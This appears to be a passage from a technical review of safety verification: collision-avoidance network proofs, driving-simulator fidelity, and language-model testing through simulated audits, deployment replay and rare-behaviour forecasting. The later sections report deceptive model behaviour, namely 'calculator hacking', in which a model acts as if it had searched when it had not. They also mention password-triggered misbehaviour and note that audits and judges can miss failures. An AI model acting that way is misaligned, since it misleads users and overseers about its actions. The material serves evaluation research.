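The two remedies work well together. If the verifier splits the starting set at x = 0, each ReLU stays on or stays off throughout each half, so the linear bounds become exact. Two pieces then give better results than 58 pieces did with interval bounds.

Zonotopes can carry such dependencies from one step to the next through their shared coefficients. The reachability tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the coefficients, so they can represent curved sets. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes this method.

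*Closing the Loop* treats the entire run as one large network. It joins a copy of the controller and the motion equations for each time step, so linear bounds can relate a late state directly to the starting state. Branch and bound can then split a neuron in any copy, or the state at any time. The drawback is size, because a 50-step run contains 50 copies of the controller. Earlier methods used a mixed-integer solver on a similar structure, which does not scale to large networks.

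A verifier can also check the system without following the run. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to do this with a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. In the example, V = x² works because one step reduces it to x²/4. If V falls at every state except the target where V is at most some limit c, a run that starts among those states never leaves them.

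This condition involves only one step, so no error builds up over time, and α,β-CROWN can check it like any other property of a network. The difficulty is finding a suitable V. If the check fails, the system may be unsafe, or V may be a poor choice. Li and colleagues describe ways to train V as a second network alongside the controller.

### Working backwards from a collision

The ACAS Xu networks are a hard test for closed-loop methods because control switches among 45 small networks and the aircraft can start from a very wide range of positions and speeds. Earlier closed-loop analyses had covered small sets of starting states or a simplified version of the system. Bak and Tran set out to prove the original networks safe under all their operating conditions.

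They made the task as easy for the networks as possible. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The networks issue a new advisory every second. A collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

Their method first changes the system by quantising its state. Before a network runs, the software rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to the middle of a grid cell. Every state in a cell then leads to the same advisory, so one run of the network gives the advisory for the whole cell. The verifier doesn't need to analyse the network's layers, so the method works for networks of any size or type. It needs a small number of state variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially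 with the number of variables.

The search then starts from the collisions and goes back in time:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small parts. For each part, assume one of the five advisories was in force during the last second.
2. Compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. With a fixed advisory, the equations of motion are linear, so this calculation is exact.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps the earlier positions, and keep only the cells where it gives the assumed advisory. The previous advisory determines which network is in use, so the algorithm tries all five possibilities.
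4. Repeat from step 2 with the states that remain.

If no states remain, no path leads to that part of the collision states. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete path from normal flight to a collision, because the networks only become active within that distance. This path exists in the quantised system, and Bak and Tran check whether it also exists in the original by rerunning the system from the path's starting state without rounding.

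If the replay ends safely, they halve the size of the grid cells, one kind of variable at a time, and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows the quantised system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

### The collisions

Bak and Tran began with coarse cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 parts to check. The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. Without refining the grid, they replayed the starting states on the original networks, and the aircraft collided there too.

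| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Length of run | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | about 1 minute | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | about 1 minute | The aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the network turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 seconds | The network keeps advising a right turn during the final seconds |
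| 111 | 390 | 159 seconds | The network switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. In the fourth case, the switch happens just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision.

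Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they next tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. The quantised system was safe when the controlled aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the cells were half as large for position and speed. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the quantised system was unsafe, and refining the grid eventually led to the third collision in the table. The violation is narrow, as the two aircraft are 498.5 feet apart at the decisive moment.

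The safety proof does not apply to the original networks, whose advisories can vary within a cell. It would apply if a developer kept the rounding in the deployed system, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could occur between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to cover those intervals.

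An earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system, took 227 processor-hours to cover 74 million parts at one fixed pair of speeds. At the same speeds, the backward method took 61 seconds to prove that the quantised version of the larger ACAS Xu networks was safe.

The findings concern networks that researchers proposed as a compressed replacement for the lookup table in an early ACAS Xu prototype. They do not show a fault in a deployed collision avoidance system.

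### What simulation had found

Earlier research on the compressed networks simulated 1.5 million encounters and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those simulations included sensor errors, so they did not show whether the networks themselves were at fault. Evaluations of this kind also compare total collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

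Bak and Tran ran their own simulations under the ideal assumptions of their proof, drawing starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They simulated 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with the vertical separation shrinking over time. About 1,700 of the same-altitude encounters ended in a collision. Only about seven of the others did, because the aircraft also have to reach the same altitude at the right moment.

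Random simulation was enough to show that the networks were unsafe, but it was misleading about the conditions that led to collisions. In the same-altitude collisions it found, the intruder always flew faster than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. With changing altitude, the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 343 feet per second in the simulated collisions but reached 964 in the backward search. A developer relying on the simulations could have concluded that only very slow aircraft facing very fast intruders were at risk.

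### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH competition tests tools on closed loops, as VNN-COMP does for networks on their own. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The tools were CORA, immrax, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. In the table, "verified" means that a tool proved the required behaviour for every starting state, and "falsified" means that it found a run that violates the requirement.

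| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered (control steps) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | Verified by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 20 s (20) or 5 s (10) | All three controllers verified |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | Verified by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s (10) | Three cases verified, five falsified |
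| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | Verified by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20) or 0.4 s (20) | One controller verified, one falsified |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | Falsified by three tools |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | Verified by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | Verified by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | Unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s (30) | Both controllers verified |
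| Pole on a cart (CartPole) | 4 | 10 s (500) | Verified only for a smaller starting set |

Some of these results cover less than the original question. In vertical collision avoidance, the pilot can respond to an advisory with different accelerations, and the property should hold for every choice. The tools checked only two strategies, always picking the middle acceleration or always picking the worst one at that moment. For the quadrotor, only six of the 12 variables are uncertain at the start.

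The single pendulum shows that the timing of commands can affect whether a system is safe. Three tools verified the pendulum with a controller that issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that adjust their command continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption. Both results can be right because the same network forms a different closed loop in each case.

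No tool did best on every benchmark. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. On one double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown", but CROWN-Reach succeeded in 67 seconds with 225 pieces. The way a controller was trained also made a large difference. On the navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds for a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

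Docking has only four state variables and simple motion, yet no tool has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety property, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the set of states CORA computed also grew very large over the 40 seconds, even though the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach did prove the property with the range of starting speeds halved.

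CartPole is hard to verify because the controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can grow at each of 500 steps. Frequent commands caused the same problem in the taxiing analysis by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, where the older approach proved nothing at 100 updates per second. CORA verified CartPole after reducing the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of starting states.

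### Longer runs, larger networks and cameras

Sasaki and colleagues report almost the same set of solved problems as in 2025. None of the verified runs has more than 50 control steps, except in the reduced version of CartPole. The slowest ACAS Xu collision took 159 steps, so a forward analysis that stopped after 50 would have ended long before it happened.

The controllers are also small. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, whereas tools that check networks in isolation can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. Backward search with quantised states avoids the limit on network size but not the limit on the number of state variables, because ten grid values for each of 12 variables would produce a trillion cells.

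None of the 12 benchmarks includes a camera. Even the 8 × 16 greyscale images from the taxiing aircraft give a network 128 inputs, more than ten times as many as the largest controller in the competition has. The proofs described earlier, which replace the camera with an image generator, cover only the images that the generator can produce.

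## Whether the simulator can be trusted

A counterexample from a simulator shows only that the simulated system fails. The simulator may allow events that can't happen in reality, so the failure can be a false alarm. It may also leave out whatever causes a real failure, and then simulated testing can't find that failure. The second error is more dangerous because engineers can examine a simulated crash and try to reproduce it, but they have nothing to examine when the simulator misses a failure.

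Most of the evidence below comes from driving, where researchers can run the same test in several simulators and then repeat it with a car on a closed track.

### Where the errors come from

Simulated driving can differ from real driving in four respects:

- the sensor data, such as camera images and the distance measurements from LiDAR, which scans the surroundings with laser light
- the vehicle's motion in response to steering, throttle and brakes
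- the behaviour of other road users
- the list of scenarios, which may leave out situations that occur on real roads

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated the first two with a small model car, two indoor tracks and a simulated copy of the car and tracks. They tested a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and a system that detects obstacles with LiDAR and plans a path around them. Between full simulation and full reality, they added two settings in which the real car drove but some or all of its sensor data was artificial. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

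| Course and driving system | Real car | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, LiDAR system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, LiDAR system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

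The simulator overestimated failures in some tests and underestimated them in others. On the hard course, the camera network failed every simulated run but no real one. In the new room, it failed every real run but no simulated one, probably because the simulated images did not show how different the room looked to a real camera. The LiDAR system failed half its real runs on the hard course and none of its simulated ones.

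Sensor data caused most of the disagreement. When the researchers gave the LiDAR system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs too. The setting with real sensor data matched the real car's number of failures in every row, but each row has only three to eight runs, which is too few to show that the underlying failure rates are equal.

### The same tests in two simulators

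Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than comparing a simulator with a car. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulators use a basic model of the car's motion or a two-dimensional world, and the detailed ones model the physics and the scene much more fully. The verdicts from the two simulators matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

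The simulators are less consistent than these figures suggest, because most of the matches were scenarios that passed in both. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one, only about 4% to 7% failed in both.

This badly affects searches for violations, because they move towards whatever the simulator scores as dangerous. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches in the simple simulator ran about 3,700 tests and found no failure that also occurred in the detailed one. Searches that used only the detailed simulator found about 129 failures each, with roughly half as many tests.

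In *SimFusion*, a classifier predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and the search uses the simple one only where it expects agreement. On average, this found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone did in the same time. It is less suitable for showing that a system is safe. In a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for emergency braking and 16% for motorway driving.

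Adding detail to simulators does not guarantee that they will agree. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity, using three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. They counted a failure as confirmed only if it occurred in all five reruns in each of the other simulators. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were confirmed.

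They then searched with two simulators at once and kept the failures that occurred in both. On average, 70% of these also occurred in the third simulator, but this share varied widely. For one network, 99% of the failures shared by BeamNG and Donkey also occurred in Udacity, while for another only 25% did.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) also reports a failure only when two simulators agree. Their agreement predicted failures in a third simulation, a detailed copy of a small physical car, better than either simulator did alone. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but may miss more violations. If only one simulator models the effect that causes a real failure, the other won't show the failure, and the tester will discard a genuine problem. Simulators can also agree because they share an error. For example, two simulators that supply perfect obstacle positions would both have passed the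 LiDAR system that failed half its real runs.

### Runs that do not repeat

In some simulators, the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, even though nothing has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. The share of flaky tests ranged from 1%, in a setup that tested only lane keeping, to 74%.

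Sometimes both results are plausible, as when a car narrowly misses a cyclist in one run and hits the cyclist in the next. Other results are plainly artificial. In one rerun, a car left the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building, though it had driven normally before.

A later study, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin's *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the causes. It ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used detailed simulator, and the results changed in 96 of them (44%). This count includes any change in the number of violations, not only switches between pass and fail. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave different results. The two figures are not directly comparable because the driving systems and scenarios also differed.

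In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs had already diverged by the third set of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause lies in how the simulator sets up a scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several general causes. Tasks that run in parallel can finish in a different order, rounding errors can accumulate, and some programs schedule events by the computer's clock instead of simulated time. A small difference can change the whole run. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash. In other runs it stayed slightly behind, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to continue.

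Deliberate randomness is easier to handle than unintended randomness because a tester can fix the random seed. Adaptive stress testing relies on replaying seeds to reproduce earlier runs, which doesn't work if the simulator produces different results from the same seed.

Testers can run each scenario several times and report how often it fails. A scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row, so a few passing reruns are not enough to dismiss a failure. Amini and colleagues found that repeating each random test and keeping its worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running it once.

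A simulator that always gives the same result can still be unrealistic. Real tests also vary, so such a simulator shows only one of the possible outcomes.

### From the simulator to the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated results with those of a full-sized car. They built a detailed simulated copy of a California test site from LiDAR scans and photographs. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source Apollo driving software, had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

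Of 1,294 simulated tests, about 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was a good guide to where failures might be, which matters because track tests take a lot of work. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day completing around 25 runs.

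The simulator's "safe" verdicts are harder to rely on. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one unsafe result among them would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. A far lower rate could still matter because so many tests pass in simulation. If 1% of those tests were unsafe on the track, that would be about 13 tests, nearly as many as the 16 real failures expected among the 26 tests that failed in simulation.

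Results for individual tests also differed widely. One test had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in its first track run. In another, the distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five track runs.

The track tests could not show whether the simulated pedestrian behaved like a real one, because the dummy on the track followed the same script. It moved on a motorised platform in a straight line, with one pause. In one unsafe run, the driving software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would go around the car. Neither the simulator nor the track tests could measure how often a real person would walk around the car.

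### Validating a simulator

Validation means measuring how far a simulator's results are from reality for a particular use. Fremont and colleagues did this by matching runs. A general version of their procedure is:

1. Drive the real vehicle and record the movements of everything involved.
2. Set up the simulator with the timings and distances that actually occurred, which may differ from the planned ones.
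3. Run the simulation several times to measure its own variation.
4. Calculate the difference between the real and simulated runs, and compare it with the safety margin.
5. State the conditions for which these measurements are valid.

The second step separates errors in the simulator from errors in carrying out the test. On the track, for example, someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

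Fremont and colleagues used two measures to compare real and simulated runs. Dynamic time warping aligns two runs in time and gives roughly the average distance between them. The Skorokhod distance gives the worst deviation in position or timing, in metres or seconds. For four track runs, the average distance between the real car's path and simulations of the same run was 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 among the simulations. The worst deviations were 5.1 to 10.9 between real and simulated paths and 1.1 to 3.7 among the simulations.

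For a safety property, the worst deviation matters more, because it must be smaller than the safety margin. Even the safest of the seven tests cleared the 2.5-metre limit by only 3.45 metres in simulation, which is less than the smallest of the measured worst deviations. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. As with surrogates, even a small error would not have been a proof, because it would have been measured only on a sample of runs.

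Testers can also check parts of a simulator separately. Lambertenghi and colleagues sent the same recorded commands to the real and simulated model cars and compared their movements. The simulated car's turning radius was about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's averaged 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. Comparing only right turns would have missed the much larger error in left turns.

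Validation needs a stated domain, meaning a list of the conditions that the matched runs cover. For a full-sized car, it might specify speeds, road types, weather, lighting and sensor models. A simulator validated for dry roads in daylight may be wrong about braking on ice or about what a camera records at night. The domain also has to match the purpose of the test. A simulator that gives a path planner exact obstacle positions may be adequate for checking the planner, but it can't show whether the car will detect the obstacles.

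### What the UN rules require

Regulators have begun to require evidence that simulations are credible. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to enter into force in about a month.

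Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). They also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. Under the regulation's safety-case approach, the manufacturer presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Monitoring continues once the vehicles are in use.

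A companion proposal for a global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-road testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes these as parts of one validation process, so simulation would not be the only test. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), published by the law firm Sidley before the June vote, explains that countries would have to implement the proposed regulation through their own rules.

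It is still difficult to decide how credible a simulation must be. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes frameworks for assessing simulations. In May 2026, experts discussed drawing on the driverless rules for virtual testing under other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still had to agree on. The same quantities decided the track comparison above, where the simulator found real failures but its errors exceeded the safety margins.

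### Waymo's crash record and the freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one of the longest records of driverless operation. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a record avoids the first three sources of simulator error because the sensors, vehicles and other road users are all real.

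On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car encountered highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a car trying to pass patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them.

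The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Its order applied only to California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars continued to operate on ordinary streets.

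The crash record and the suspension are consistent because they concern different events. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. But driving into a closure where people are working is dangerous even if nobody is hit.

The record also averages over everything the cars do. By the zero-failure bound, an event that never happened in 270 million independent miles probably happens less than once per 90 million miles. But the relevant sample for behaviour at freeway closures is the number of closures the cars encountered, which is almost certainly far smaller. The cars could handle closures badly without much effect on their overall crash rate.

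Simulation can supply many more examples of a rare situation if someone includes it in the list of scenarios. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), a study of two industrial driving simulators, calls it infeasible to cover all possible scenarios. Even a known problem, such as a road closure, is hard to cover fully because closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting, lane layouts and worker movements.

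Waymo had already faced a restriction and taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, according to Technopolis News, yet its cars entered construction zones again. The DMV will lift the new restriction only when the company shows that its corrections work. Replaying the known incidents in a simulator could show that the revised software handles those closures. A broader claim would also require tests on different closures, in a simulator validated for how real cones, barriers and signs appear to the car's sensors.

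## Language models and agents in simulated environments

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score called a logit for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 runs of the network. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to run programs or send email. The proofs that work for collision avoidance networks are infeasible for the most capable language models, so developers mostly test these models in simulated conversations.

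### Why proofs do not reach these models

In the 2026 verification competition, vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters were often too hard for exact tools, even though the tools only had to check whether a slight change to an image leaves its label unchanged. The largest language models with public weights have about a trillion parameters.

Attention layers, as well as size, make language models hard to verify exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verifiers scale poorly to these layers, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from others. For a pair of tokens, an attention layer multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. It then raises e to the power of each total to set how much weight each token gets.

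Linear bounds on these products are loose. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, even the best linear bounds allow their product to be anything from −1 to 1 when both are 0. A typical attention layer adds 64 such products and divides by 8, so the bounds allow a result anywhere from −8 to 8. The layer then exponentiates this result, and e⁸ is about 3,000, so the bounds on the token's weight before normalization run from about 1/3,000 to 3,000. Splitting the region narrows these ranges but never makes a product exactly linear, whereas a ReLU becomes linear once its state is fixed.

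It is also hard to define a region of text inputs for a verifier to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. Verifiers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest ε such that changing the embeddings by up to ε never changes the network's answer. The result covers replacing a word with a synonym whose embedding is within ε, but not a paraphrase of a different length. The region also includes many points that match no word, which can cause false alarms.

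The hardest problem is stating the property to be checked. A few inequalities describe the forbidden outputs for ACAS Xu, but no such description exists for "does not deceive the user". Whether "I ran the tests and they passed" is deceptive depends on whether the agent ran the tests and what the results were. A developer could train a classifier to recognise deceptive replies and forbid that label, but a proof would then show only that no reply receives the label, and the classifier can mislabel replies.

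### Audits with simulated users and tools

In a simulated audit, other language models play the people and machines that the tested model would deal with. A typical audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a scenario, for example that the model is handling a company's accounts and comes across signs of fraud.
2. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls.
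3. The auditor continues the conversation over many turns, adapting its messages to the replies and probing for bad behaviour.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind called Petri in October 2025. The first tests covered 14 leading models and found problems including deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and introduced measures to make the simulations more realistic.

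In May 2026 Anthropic handed its AI testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can adjust each independently, and adds a component called Dish to make tests more realistic.

An audit is a form of falsification, so when it finds no failures, the auditor may not have tried the messages that would cause them. The share of bad transcripts doesn't measure how likely the model is to fail in ordinary use, because the auditor picks messages to provoke failures and real users mostly don't.

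Errors by the judge matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains deception, and that the judge catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless transcripts. Among 100,000 transcripts, it flags 90 deceptive ones and 999 harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. People can read the flagged transcripts and remove the false alarms, but the ten missed cases are much harder to find because they are scattered among almost 99,000 unflagged transcripts.

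### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt to predict how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader, also a language model, checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader measures the actual rate.

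The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the procedure after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. Most of replay's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

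That correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every version, so a forecaster could do well by assuming that rates don't change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9.

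The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removed any difference between old and new users. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulated setting evidently differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

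Agents make the setting harder to copy because their tools act on files, programs and websites that change. Running an untested model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model make up the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, records of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services.

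Outsiders cannot normally use a company's private conversations, so the researchers also replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

All these forecasts depend on future users resembling past ones. The main study left out business customers, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Its forecasts also cover only the model's next reply, not later turns.

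### Forecasting the worst query

Replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Even if a replay of that size finds no failures, the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of about 3 per million.

Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model usually chooses its tokens with some randomness, so each query has its own chance of producing a given behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. A tester can compute the probability of a particular output from the model's token probabilities without seeing the model produce it. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour looks safe in an ordinary test, but that probability still gives some information about how bad other queries could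 be.

The method extrapolates from the largest elicitation probabilities in the test. The tester converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores often form nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such high scores are. The tester fits this line to the queries with the highest scores and extends it to rarer, higher scores.

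Suppose that, among 10,000 test queries, the 100th worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the 10th worst has 10⁻⁶. Making the query ten times rarer has reduced the exponent from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. On a straight line, each further factor of ten reduces it by another quarter:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
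| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

A test in which the behaviour almost certainly never appeared can therefore predict a query, among a million, that produces it about once in 340 attempts. (A real forecast would use more than two points.)

Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above some threshold, and the total risk over all queries. They tested whether they could predict the share even when no test query had crossed the threshold, and found the forecasts effective in every setting they tried. A rival method, which fits a log-normal distribution, moderately underestimated the extreme values but severely underestimated the share of dangerous queries, because a small error in the extreme values can make crossing a threshold seem much rarer than it is.

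The straight-line forecast extends a trend among queries that resemble those in the test. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular password, and no test query contains that password, the forecast will miss the failure. Someone who deliberately looks for bad queries can also find ones that cause much worse behavior than any of a million ordinary queries.

The method needs the elicitation probability of each test query, which is hard to measure when a behaviour can be worded in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues change the model's internal numerical values so that it gives harmful replies more readily, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. This takes far fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly. They then use the estimates to forecast the worst case. For example, if one query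 in a million has a risk above some limit, a million queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query.

### Estimates from inside the network

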